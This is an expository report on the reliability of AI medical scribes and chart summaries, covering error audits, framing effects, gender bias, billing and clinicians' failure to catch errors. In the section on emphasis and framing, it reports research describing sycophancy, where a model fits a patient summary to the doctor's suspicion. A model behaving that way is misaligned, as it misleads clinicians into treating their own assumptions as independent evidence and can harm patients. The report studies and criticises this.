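A hospital choosing a scribe can learn more from these questions than from the rate itself:

1. What is the rate a percentage of? A rate per sentence or per data point will nearly always look better than a rate per note. The vendor should be able to supply the number of notes with at least one serious error.
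2. What counted as an error, and can the hospital see the reviewers' instructions? Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that advertised capturing 90.2% of the relevant information, but counted missing information only if it was major or critical.
3. How did the reviewers look for omissions? A doctor's memory, a checklist, a full transcript and a colleague's note will each give a different answer.
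4. Which errors did nobody look for? Fox and colleagues did not search specifically for stigmatizing language or wrong drug codes, so their results cannot show that these are rare.
5. What information did the scribe have, and how good was the sound? A test in a quiet room says little about a noisy clinic, and a test without the patient's record may exaggerate some errors that a connected scribe would avoid.
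6. When did the test take place, and on which version? Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three products, so they could only date their results.
7. How did clinicians' notes for the same visits score under the same instructions?
8. What does the same method find in the hospital's own consultations? Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model use for all 565 notes, though a hospital would also need data agreements before sending patients' conversations to the model companies. It would need a large enough sample, too. Their subset of 115 notes gave a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6%, which is too wide to distinguish between two scribes whose true rates are ten points apart.

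## Changes of emphasis, certainty and framing

A summary can mislead a clinician even if every statement in it is correct, because readers also draw conclusions from what comes first and how certain the text sounds. Suppose Mrs. Pask's new family doctor asks for a summary three weeks after her ulcer bled, and this time the model receives her whole chart, including the scanned letter. It might produce this:

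> A 71-year-old woman had a possible TIA in 2024, when her speech was slurred for an hour. The emergency physician considered migraine more likely, and her neurology appointment never took place. She started daily aspirin after the episode but no longer takes it, because her gastroenterologist stopped it three weeks ago for a bleeding stomach ulcer. Biopsies were positive for *H. pylori* and negative for cancer. She takes pantoprazole 40 mg twice a day. She is allergic to penicillin; her throat swelled after amoxicillin, and she needed epinephrine.

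Or it might produce this:

> A 71-year-old woman had a bleeding stomach ulcer three weeks ago. Biopsies were positive for *H. pylori* and negative for cancer. She is allergic to penicillin. Her throat swelled after she took amoxicillin, and she needed epinephrine. She takes pantoprazole 40 mg twice a day. Her gastroenterologist stopped the daily aspirin she started in 2024 after an hour of slurred speech. The emergency physician considered migraine more likely than TIA. Her neurology appointment never took place.

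The two summaries contain the same facts, so both would score perfectly on an error count. A hurried doctor who gets the first will probably think about preventing a stroke and may restart the aspirin, which could make the ulcer bleed again. The second points toward treating the infection with antibiotics other than amoxicillin and not restarting the aspirin.

EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* describes a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA* by Katherine Goodman, who teaches epidemiology at the University of Maryland, and two colleagues. They argued that there are many accurate ways to summarize a record, and that differences in length, organization and tone could all influence a clinician's decision. When Goodman gave GPT-4 the same discharge documents and the same prompt more than once, the summaries differed in which conditions they listed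 and which parts of the history they emphasized.

Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or about pneumonia. Goodman calls this sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to expect. It can be useful, since a doctor worried about a heart attack wants the cardiac history. But the doctor may then take the summary as independent support for the suspicion that shaped it. Goodman tried only a small sample of documents on a model that is now old, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

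### Uncertain diagnoses

A summary can lose a doctor's doubt by stating an uncertain diagnosis as settled, or by keeping the word "possible" but dropping the competing diagnosis. In the second case, a doctor might read "possible TIA" without learning that the physician who examined the patient thought migraine more likely.

Some of MedAgentBrief's drafts at Stanford had gaps of this kind. According to TechTarget, the researchers found that these did not alter immediate management decisions. However, a discharge summary is mainly for doctors who will make decisions later. Whether Mrs. Pask had a TIA made little difference to the treatment of her bleeding ulcer, but her family doctor needs to know when considering aspirin a month later.

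It is hard to say how often AI tools turn a doubt into a firm statement. In Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes, the strict reviewers accepted 25 of 552 candidate errors in which a note presented a plan or possibility as done or definite. That was the lowest acceptance rate of any category, perhaps because reviewers must judge how much certainty the conversation justified. Clinicians also turn doubts into firm statements, as in the "little contusion" note from Fox and colleagues' companion paper.

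Changing one word can also alter how serious a condition appears. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the record had "moderate." This is an inaccuracy rather than a change of emphasis, but the sentence would look equally plausible with either word.

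Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied the opposite problem, in which an unwarranted doubt spreads from note to note. They used the records of 300 hospital patients, written before LLMs existed. One model reworded a passage in each record and then added an unsupported diagnosis, phrased as a possibility. A second model summarized each patient's hospital course twice, once from the record with the added diagnosis and once from the record without it.

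The main model tested repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% stated it as confirmed. This is some reassurance that models don't routinely turn possible diagnoses into confirmed ones, at least in a single round of summarizing.

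An unsupported possibility can still cause trouble. A physician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of these appeared in the summaries, and the physician thought five of those seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The usual measures of summary quality did not detect the additions.

Liu and colleagues describe how such a diagnosis could arise without being planted. A patient keeps asking about a cancer's return, so the doctor writes that it is "unlikely". A model may then list recurrence among the possible diagnoses, as if the doctor were actively considering it.

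Researchers also tested what happens when AI summaries accumulate in a record. Hospital course summaries written from the record were slightly worse when it contained added AI summaries than when it contained the same amount of copied human text. Having a model reword the copied text made no difference, so the cause was probably what the AI summaries included and left out, not their style.

### Lost order and buried details

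The order of events often determines what a statement means. In the UCSF study of emergency summaries, Williams and colleagues found two cases in which GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. One summary gave the plan as waiting for laboratory results and advice from psychiatry. The note included that plan, from when one doctor handed over to another, but it also included the final decision that the patient could safely go home.

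Prominence is harder to judge because it depends on what the reader needs. MedAgentBrief's drafts underemphasized some details. In a clearer case from Fox and colleagues' audit, a clinician told a patient to get in touch urgently if they had sudden weight gain, but the scribe attached the symptom to the instruction for booking a routine appointment. A search for "weight gain" would find it in the note, but a nurse relying on the note when the patient called might offer an appointment in two weeks.

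### Reports and plans recorded as events

The same audit found many notes in which the scribe kept a topic from the conversation but changed its status, for example by recording a plan as a completed action. These are mostly inaccuracies, but like shifts of emphasis, they involve topics that did come up, so a reader who remembers the conversation only vaguely may not notice the change.

| In the consultation | In the note | Findings of this kind | Consultations |
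|---|---|---|---|
| A telephone call, so no physical examination | Examination findings | 42 | 10 |
| An ECG (heart tracing) still to arrange | An ECG done that day | 32 | 11 |
| A question about whether an earlier doctor had explained aspirin's risks | Advice about those risks, given that day | 20 | 8 |
| A choice between two antibiotics | Two prescriptions | 14 | 4 |
| A thumb splint, proposed and then withdrawn | A thumb splint, applied | 11 | 1 |

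These counts include duplicates. The 42 findings about telephone calls represent about 13 distinct errors, made by two of the three scribes. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. Fox and colleagues can't give a rate for this error because they don't know how many of the other consultations were by telephone.

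Where a description comes from affects how much a doctor can rely on it. A patient's description of a rash as flat and pale is useful but uncertain. If the same words appear under "physical examination," the next doctor will assume that a trained person looked at the skin, and may not look again. In another consultation, a scribe listed a temperature that the patient had taken at home among the vital signs, and wrongly recorded it as 13.7°C. Any reader would question that number, but would assume a plausible one had been measured in the clinic.

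People correct themselves when they talk, and AI scribes can miss the correction. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately added, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm." Notes from two of the scribes recorded the spica as applied. Fox and colleagues single out this case because it fitted none of the published categories of scribe error. The scribes had treated a withdrawn remark as the final decision, rather than inventing the splint. One consultation with about two distinct errors can't show how often this happens.

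### Differences between groups of patients

A single summary cannot reveal whether a model consistently describes one group's illnesses less directly than another's. Rickman (2025), at the London School of Economics, tested for this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in one part of London. Rickman had a model copy each description, changing only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Software then checked that the two versions matched apart from gendered words.

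Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two were from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two were older models used as benchmarks, BART and T5. The paired descriptions were otherwise identical, so any consistent difference between their summaries had to come from the summarizing model.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Gemma showed the most:

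| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women's version | Men's version |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Text," as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's needs" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The average difference was small, at about 4.1 physical health terms per summary for men and 3.9 for women, but some individual pairs differed much more. In one pair, the man went to the hospital after a fall and received treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19," while the woman with the same history had "subsequent health complications." Gemma's summaries of men also had a more negative tone, by 0.007 on one scale from 0 to 1 and 0.042 on another, probably in part because they described illness more plainly.

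Rickman also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses for the men, and found only 18 invented medical terms across all four models. The differences therefore came mainly from leaving out or softening women's problems. In England, councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads that one applicant has a "complex medical history" and another lives in a town house may rank them differently, though the study didn't test this. The study also used small models and descriptions of no more than 500 words, so a hospital can't assume that its own, newer tool has the same bias or is free of it.

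*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found gender bias in 15 of 16 studies that tested for it, though these studies covered many tasks besides summarizing, such as writing recommendation letters.

Rickman recommends similar tests for ethnicity. A swap test detects only bias that the model adds, but the notes themselves may already treat patients differently. *Race and ethnicity and clinician linguistic expressions of doubt* (2024) used software to search hospital admission notes for language that casts doubt on patients' accounts of their symptoms, and compared its use by race and ethnicity. A faithful summary of such notes can repeat that doubt. If an emergency note contained "patient claims she had slurred speech," a summary that kept "claims" but dropped the examination would pass the suspicion on to the next doctor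 without the evidence.

### Effects on billing

Certainty also affects payment. Under American coding rules for outpatient visits, a clinic cannot code a diagnosis that the note describes as "possible" or "probable" and has to code the symptom instead. If a scribe records Mrs. Pask's possible TIA as a TIA, the clinic can code the diagnosis. Tests and prescriptions can also raise a visit's billing level, so a scribe that lists two antibiotic options as two prescriptions may make the visit look more complex than it was.

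A rise in billing after a clinic adopts a scribe would not prove that this was happening, because busy doctors leave problems they dealt with out of their notes, and a fuller note may let the clinic charge correctly for the first time. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to compare the codes with recordings of the visits, which many clinics delete within weeks. None of the scribe audits described above made that comparison. The extra $167 a month per clinician in the study of five health systems came from additional visits, so it isn't evidence of higher coding.

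### Whether wording changes clinicians' decisions

Few experiments have tested whether the wording of an AI summary changes what clinicians do. The closest is in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which started with 100 written medical cases. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation about each case, then rewrote the patient's answers as a third-person summary. Medical students read the original case, the conversation or the summary, and no student saw the same case twice. For each case, they decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed resources such as a test or a specialist.

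Students who read the summaries recommended home management over 30% more often than those who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources 20% less often. They also agreed with each other less. When LLMs answered the same questions, their recommendations hardly differed between the summaries and the original cases, so a hospital that tested its summaries only on other LLMs would have missed the effect.

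The experiment can't show that wording was the cause, because the students may have been reacting to missing information. If GPT-4, playing the doctor, never asked about a symptom, the summary would lack it. The experiment also had no correct answers to compare with, so the students may have been right to order fewer tests. A cleaner experiment would give practicing clinicians one of two summaries with identical facts, like the pair for Mrs. Pask, and compare their next steps.

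Research on human judgment suggests that such an experiment would find a difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites studies in which people judged a medical treatment differently depending on whether the same information was framed positively or negatively. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* describes how a triage label or another clinician's first impression can influence a later diagnosis too much. Clinicians often read a chart summary before anything else, so its first line could easily have the same effect.

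Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on a related experiment in which physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own opinion. Summaries don't usually make recommendations, so their influence may be weaker. It may also be harder to notice, because there is usually no explicit recommendation for the doctor to disagree with.

### The reply that people select too

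All summaries are selective, including those clinicians write. A resident who introduces a patient on rounds as "the GI bleed" has already decided what matters, and a tired resident may forget to mention the patient's migraine. Since no summary is neutral, it would be unfair to reject AI summaries for not being neutral.

Comparisons of AI-written and clinician-written summaries don't clearly favor either. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, which tested older models, reviewers rated physicians' notes 4.76 out of 5 for curation and the LLM's notes 4.24. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI's summary had the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases, and reviewers often described the AI's text as neutral and chronological.

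The reply is right that leaving things out is not in itself a reason to object to AI summaries, but residents and models differ in ways that matter. A resident usually knows why the next doctor needs the summary and can answer questions about it afterward. Habits also vary from one resident to another, so a resident who plays down women's symptoms affects only some of a hospital's patients, while a model that does so affects every such patient whose chart it summarizes, possibly at hundreds of hospitals.

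A model's tendencies, however, are much easier to measure than a clinician's. A resident asked to summarize 617 patients twice, once as men and once as women, would notice. Rickman did this with four models and found one with no detectable difference between the two sets of summaries, so a hospital can use the same test to choose a model.

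## How well clinicians catch errors in a draft

Hospitals count on clinicians to correct an AI draft before it enters the chart or goes to a patient. In the few experiments that have tested how well they do this, clinicians missed many of the errors, including one that could have killed a child. But these experiments used invented cases or strict time limits, and researchers have hardly studied the notes that clinicians edit and sign in everyday practice.

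### Why a good draft is hard to check

People check less carefully when they don't expect to find errors. A doctor who has just read 19 accurate notes will probably read the twentieth less closely, so the errors that a more reliable tool still makes can be harder to catch. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, argues that doctors would stay alert if a scribe were wrong half the time, but are tempted to skim when it is nearly always right.

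The draft also affects what the doctor checks. Suppose the note of Mrs. Pask's visit says "pantoprazole once a day." Reading that, the doctor may recall prescribing it twice a day. But if the draft leaves out the ibuprofen she takes most evenings, nothing in the text prompts the doctor to think of it. To notice the omission, the doctor has to recall the consultation independently and compare it with the draft, which is nearly as much work as writing the note.

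A doctor reading a chart summary has no memory of a consultation to check it against, so they could find an omission only by reading the record the summary was meant to replace.

Errors may also be harder to catch in a well-written draft. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that fluent, assured language can make a model's output seem more reliable than it is, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

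### The editing study at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports the experiment closest to hospital work. For each of 100 hospital stays, a resident had ten minutes to read the chart, then three minutes to improve each of two summaries of the stay. An LLM had written one and the patient's physicians the other, and the resident didn't know which was which.

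Eight senior physicians then read the charts for ten minutes each and compared the edited versions, also without knowing which had started as LLM drafts. Two of them judged each pair. They never saw the unedited drafts, so any errors they found were ones the residents had left in or introduced. The study's term for these errors is "confabulations", which covers both hallucinations and inaccuracies.

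| Edited version with fewer confabulations | Comparisons, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The physicians' | 52 |
| The LLM's | 19 |
| No difference | 129 |

The difference was slight in 43 of the 52 comparisons that favored the physicians' version. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the errors as inaccuracies in "AI-originated drafts," which could give the impression that the senior physicians were judging unedited AI output.

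The researchers call the result the first evidence that LLM drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. But they did not count errors before the editing, so the LLM's drafts may have started with more errors, and the residents may have caught the same share in both kinds of draft. If the residents did check the LLM's text less carefully, the cause would have been something in the writing rather than deference to a machine, because they didn't know which text came from one.

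The LLM drafts did better on omissions. Residents removed about the same amount from both versions, but they added an average of 359 characters to the physicians' text and only 197 to the LLM's. The LLM's version probably had fewer gaps to fill, since the senior physicians rated the edited LLM versions more complete, though the residents may instead have overlooked gaps. Starting from an LLM draft produced a text with slightly more false statements but less missing information, and the overall quality scores did not differ significantly.

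In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may have been too little time for residents to detect subtle errors. A physician who had treated the patient all week would probably catch more. But physicians also write discharge summaries for patients they have just met, as April Liang did in Stanford's pilot.

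The tool also used models that are now out of date, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could not process a whole stay at once, so the tool summarized the notes, combined those summaries by day, and wrote the hospital course from the result. This often put events in the wrong order, and the senior physicians attributed many of the errors to that and to awkward wording. Newer models can process far more text at once and don't need this workaround. NYU Langone has since added source links to the drafts and planned a randomized trial of the tool in practice.

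### Planted errors in messages to patients

To measure what share of errors clinicians catch, researchers need to know where the errors are. Biro, who also audited scribe notes, took part in a study that planted them in AI-drafted replies to patients' online messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practicing primary care physicians reviewed 18 such drafts and could edit each one before "sending" it to a fictitious patient. Four drafts contained a serious error:

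- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognize signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. Between seven and nine sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least four edited each draft but left its error in. Only one physician corrected all four errors.

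The physicians still viewed the drafts favorably after missing the errors. Nineteen called the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

The result may not carry over directly to scribe notes. A doctor checking a scribe's draft took part in the conversation, but these physicians had never met the patients. They may also have been less careful because the simulation had no real consequences. But more than a fifth of the simulation's drafts contained a serious error, a much higher rate than the 5.3% that physicians reported for scribe drafts at the University of California, Davis. If attention falls as errors become rarer, physicians might miss a larger share of them in practice.

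### Whether omissions are harder to catch

An expert quoted by Federal Practitioner suspects, as Biro does, that omissions are harder to spot than other errors because the rest of the note still reads coherently.

The message experiment gives little support to the plausible idea that omissions are harder to catch than errors visible on the screen. One reply attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug and didn't mention ketoacidosis, an emergency, and 75% of the physicians missed the problem. But at least 65% also missed two visible errors, a misspelled drug name and outdated vaccination advice. With only four errors, the experiment can't show whether the type of error made the difference. The ketoacidosis reply also isn't a pure omission, since it gave a wrong explanation for the symptoms.

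The stronger evidence comes from the scribe audits. Graders who had a checklist found far more errors per visit than residents who, like clinicians signing notes at the end of the day, did not have one. However, the audits also differed in other ways.

A fair test would plant equal numbers of omissions and false statements, matched for seriousness, in scribe notes and ask the doctors who held the consultations to review the notes. If doctors caught both equally often, a hospital could use one catch rate for all errors. If they caught fewer omissions, general advice to read drafts carefully would help least with omissions, which are the most common kind of error.

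### How much clinicians edit before signing

Software can easily record how much a clinician changes a draft. In the Davis pilot, Taylor obtained the scribe vendor's editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and signed 143 notes (14.9%) without edits.

Editing varied widely among physicians who used the same product. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another changed 69.3%. Specialty explains some of this variation, since the median change was 34.4% in ear, nose and throat notes and 8.3% in family practice notes. Personal style probably explains more. A doctor who dislikes the scribe's phrasing may rewrite whole paragraphs that were already accurate.

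British family doctors also vary in how often they correct AI-drafted notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 current users of AI scribes, 41% of those users said they corrected nearly all their notes, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of notes. If many of the doctors who edit nearly every note are also in that 44%, most of their edits must be for taste or completeness rather than to fix errors.

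The amount a clinician edits a draft doesn't reliably show how well they checked it. Davis physicians reported no quality concerns in 68% of the drafts they rated, so they could have read every draft closely and still signed many unchanged. Clinicians can also edit heavily and miss an error, as when physicians reworded their messages but left the error in. A small edit can matter to a patient's treatment, since adding "possible" before "TIA" changes less than 1% of a typical note and could keep Mrs. Pask off aspirin.

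Editing figures are more useful for following one clinician over time. Suppose a doctor leaves 10% of notes unedited in the first month and 60% in the sixth. The scribe may have improved or adapted to the doctor's preferences, or the doctor may have stopped reading the drafts. Taylor recommends tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes for this reason. To find out which explanation is right, a hospital would have to compare a sample of the signed notes with the recordings.

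### Experiments with diagnostic advice

Most experiments on automation bias in medicine concern diagnostic advice, not summaries. Their advantage is that the researchers know the right answer and can control when the AI is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

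| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion, so part of each drop in accuracy may reflect help from the correct suggestions.

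Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

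Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group with the flawed set also named the right diagnosis first less often (76.1% of cases against 90.5%). Three of the six cases in the flawed set still came with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would have been about 28 points. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether people without the training would have done worse.

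One remedy is for the AI to withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians who treat hospitalized patients. The cases described people with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, or any combination. Clinicians decided on a treatment for each condition separately. They worked on three cases without AI, then on six more with an AI's estimates.

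When the AI's estimate was wrong, clinicians who saw it made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working without AI. A second group used a version that hid every wrong estimate, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers could do this only because they already knew the diagnoses, so a real system would make more mistakes about which estimates to hide.

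Hiding the wrong estimates recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment significantly more often than when they worked without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have assumed that a missing estimate meant the patient didn't have the condition, even though they all had to confirm before starting that they understood it didn't mean this.

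This finding is the most relevant to omissions, because nothing in a summary marks what was left out. If clinicians misread even the gaps that the software flags, a doctor could easily take a summary that doesn't mention a drug allergy as evidence that the patient has none.

Summaries usually make no recommendation, so doctors have less to defer to. But the clinicians in all of these experiments could check the advice against the mammogram or the written case, while a doctor who relies on a summary has only the facts it includes.

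### Errors left after review

The number of errors that reach the chart depends on both the draft and the review:

**Errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share caught)**

Clinicians may catch false statements and omissions at different rates, so the calculation has to treat them separately. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 scribe drafts in a day that together contain 10 false statements and 30 omissions. If the doctor catches 70% of the false statements and 40% of the omissions, 3 false statements and 18 omissions remain, or about one error per signed note. These values and the alternatives below are invented.

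| Illustrative assumption | False statements left | Omissions left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor catches 70% of false statements and 40% of omissions | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| The doctor catches 70% of both | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| The doctor catches 35% of both | 6.5 | 19.5 | 26 |
| The tool makes half as many errors, and the doctor checks as in the first row | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |
| The tool makes half as many errors, and the doctor stops checking | 5 | 15 | 20 |

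The 35% in the third row is the highest share of physicians who caught any one error in the message experiment.

In the first row, omissions make up 75% of the errors in the drafts and 86% of those in the signed notes, but only 63% of the errors that doctors correct. A vendor that judged its scribe by doctors' corrections would therefore underestimate how often the scribe leaves things out.

The last row shows that a better tool may not produce much better notes. The tool makes half as many errors, but the doctor no longer checks its drafts, so the total falls only from 21 to 20. False statements in the chart rise from 3 to 5 because the doctor used to be good at catching them. No study has measured whether clinicians relax this much as scribes improve, and it is an extreme assumption that they would stop checking entirely.

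A hospital should also do the calculation for serious errors alone. At the rate Davis physicians reported, a doctor who signs 20 drafts a day would see about one error a day that posed a serious risk if left uncorrected. A doctor who caught nine in ten of these errors would miss and sign about one every two working weeks, compared with about seven for a doctor who caught one in three. The Davis physicians found these errors while answering a survey that asked about them, so we can't tell from their reports how many they would have caught on an ordinary day.

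An AI draft may also start with fewer errors than a clinician's own text. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries?* describes a study of 1,294 real hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o-mini and half with the original clinician's. Twelve doctors who didn't know which were which approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with only minor changes. They also judged the AI summaries less likely to contain harmful errors or omissions. If they are right, patients could be better off with AI drafts even if the doctors who sign them catch few errors. But the approval rates depend on what the reviewing doctors noticed, and a fluent summary with an error they missed would be approved too.

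### A false diagnosis in London

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports a case in which a reviewer apparently caught an error but did not correct it.

A healthy man in his mid-20s received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about the diagnosis, and they looked through his record. An entry marked as generated by Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health, listed type 2 diabetes and medications with doses. It also reported chest pain and breathlessness from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease." He had gone to the hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis, which the entry did not mention. It gave the document's source as "Health Hospital," at 456 Care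 Road in "Health City."

His family doctor's practice used Annie to suggest summaries and codes for incoming documents, and a person reviewed each one before filing it. Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the health service, said that the reviewer noticed the mistake and started to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a one-off human error. Another health service employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

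Both may be right. People sometimes save the wrong version of a document, and every draft that contains an error gives them another chance to. Software could reduce the risk by blocking filing until the reviewer has finished or discarded the edits. It could also have flagged an address in "Health City," an error that a reviewer should never have had to catch.

A single case can't show how often false diagnoses get through review, and the explanation comes from the organization responsible. In this case, the error was discovered after filing because the invented diabetes led to an unnecessary invitation, which a healthy young man recognized as a mistake and a nurse followed up. If the summary had only left out his tonsillitis, no invitation would have alerted him. An older patient with several illnesses might have assumed the diabetes diagnosis was real.

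### What clinicians lose by not writing the note

Even a perfect draft might have a drawback, because reading the chart and writing the note help clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient. To write an assessment of Mrs. Pask, a doctor has to decide how her aspirin, her ibuprofen and her ulcer are related. A doctor who has to write "history of TIA, not on aspirin" may wonder why she isn't taking it, and then find the gastroenterologist's note. It is easier to approve that sentence in a draft without asking why. Bala makes a similar argument, but works in medical billing and offers no experiment to support it.

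*Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that AI notes miss some of this thinking. The study surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed others about how they reason. The physicians described following patients across many visits, looking for trends and reinterpreting old events in light of new ones. Much of this never gets into the chart. AI-generated notes often left out the order of events or the interpretation that connected them.

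If Yi and colleagues are right, a chart summary cannot fully replace a doctor's own reading. The summary condenses what earlier clinicians wrote, but someone still has to interpret the entries by comparing them and noticing, for instance, that Mrs. Pask's stomach pain began soon after her knees got worse. A model might make the same connection if asked, but a doctor who hasn't read the chart may not know to ask.

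The argument is weaker for notes that involve little thought. The intensive care residents in Grattan and colleagues' study mostly copied their daily notes or filled in templates, which takes hardly any judgment. Doctors who use a scribe may also think harder during the consultation because they aren't typing, so the thinking may happen earlier rather than be lost.

In one experiment, Talwalkar (2026) had students form their own judgment of a case before they saw an AI-generated note. Their clinical reasoning did not suffer, and they were discerning about what the AI had left out. Scores for the description of the patient's main complaint fell, probably because the AI notes often omitted how long the symptoms had lasted. The researchers caution that the good result may be due to students judging the case first, which clinicians don't usually have to do before they see a draft.

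The Columbia experiment also suggests that the order matters, perhaps most for doctors in training. Subramanian and Rosner say clinicians who use AI drafts for years might lose skills or start to imitate the AI's errors and biases. A resident who has never written a hospital course unaided has less skill to fall back on.

Clinicians could use the students' procedure without spending much time. Before opening the draft, Mrs. Pask's doctor might take ten seconds to write "ulcer, ibuprofen most evenings, no amoxicillin." If the draft doesn't mention ibuprofen, the doctor can catch the omission by comparing it with the note. Over 20 visits, this would take a little over three minutes, less than half of the roughly eight minutes Nabla would save at its UCLA average.

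## Links from each statement to its source

Clinicians might catch more errors if checking a statement took seconds instead of minutes. A source link opens the passage of the record that a statement came from, so the reader doesn't have to search the chart for it. NYU Langone added such links to its drafts after its editing study, and Epic's chart summaries refer readers to the notes they are based on. Links make it easier to confirm the statements in a summary, but they don't help readers find what was left out. Some links also lead to text that only partly supports the statement.

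### How software makes the links

A model can cite its sources as it writes. Stanford's MedAgentBrief does this by tagging each new statement with the note it came from. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version, requiring 14 models to follow every statement with a word-for-word quotation. Software can then search the source for the quotation and reject it if the wording doesn't match.

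Other software adds the links afterward. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a tool that links each summary sentence to the sentence in the source note that is most similar in meaning, using a comparison much like the one in Stanford's error check. The tool classifies a summary sentence as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match.

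Similar sentences can contradict each other, though. "Pantoprazole once a day" and "pantoprazole twice a day" differ by one word, so this method could easily class a wrong dose for Mrs. Pask as verified. It would also link a hallucination to its nearest match, even though the model didn't get the statement from there. *Traceable Text* (2024) generates its links with a chain of prompts and calls them synthetic because they don't necessarily reflect how the model wrote the summary.

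A model that cites sources as it writes is more likely to record the passage it used, but it can still cite the wrong passage or quote too little of the right one.

### Linking to a note or to a sentence

If a link opens a whole note, the reader still has to find the relevant line. A typical emergency note in Williams and colleagues' study would take about three minutes to read, and a link to the right sentence could cut that to seconds.

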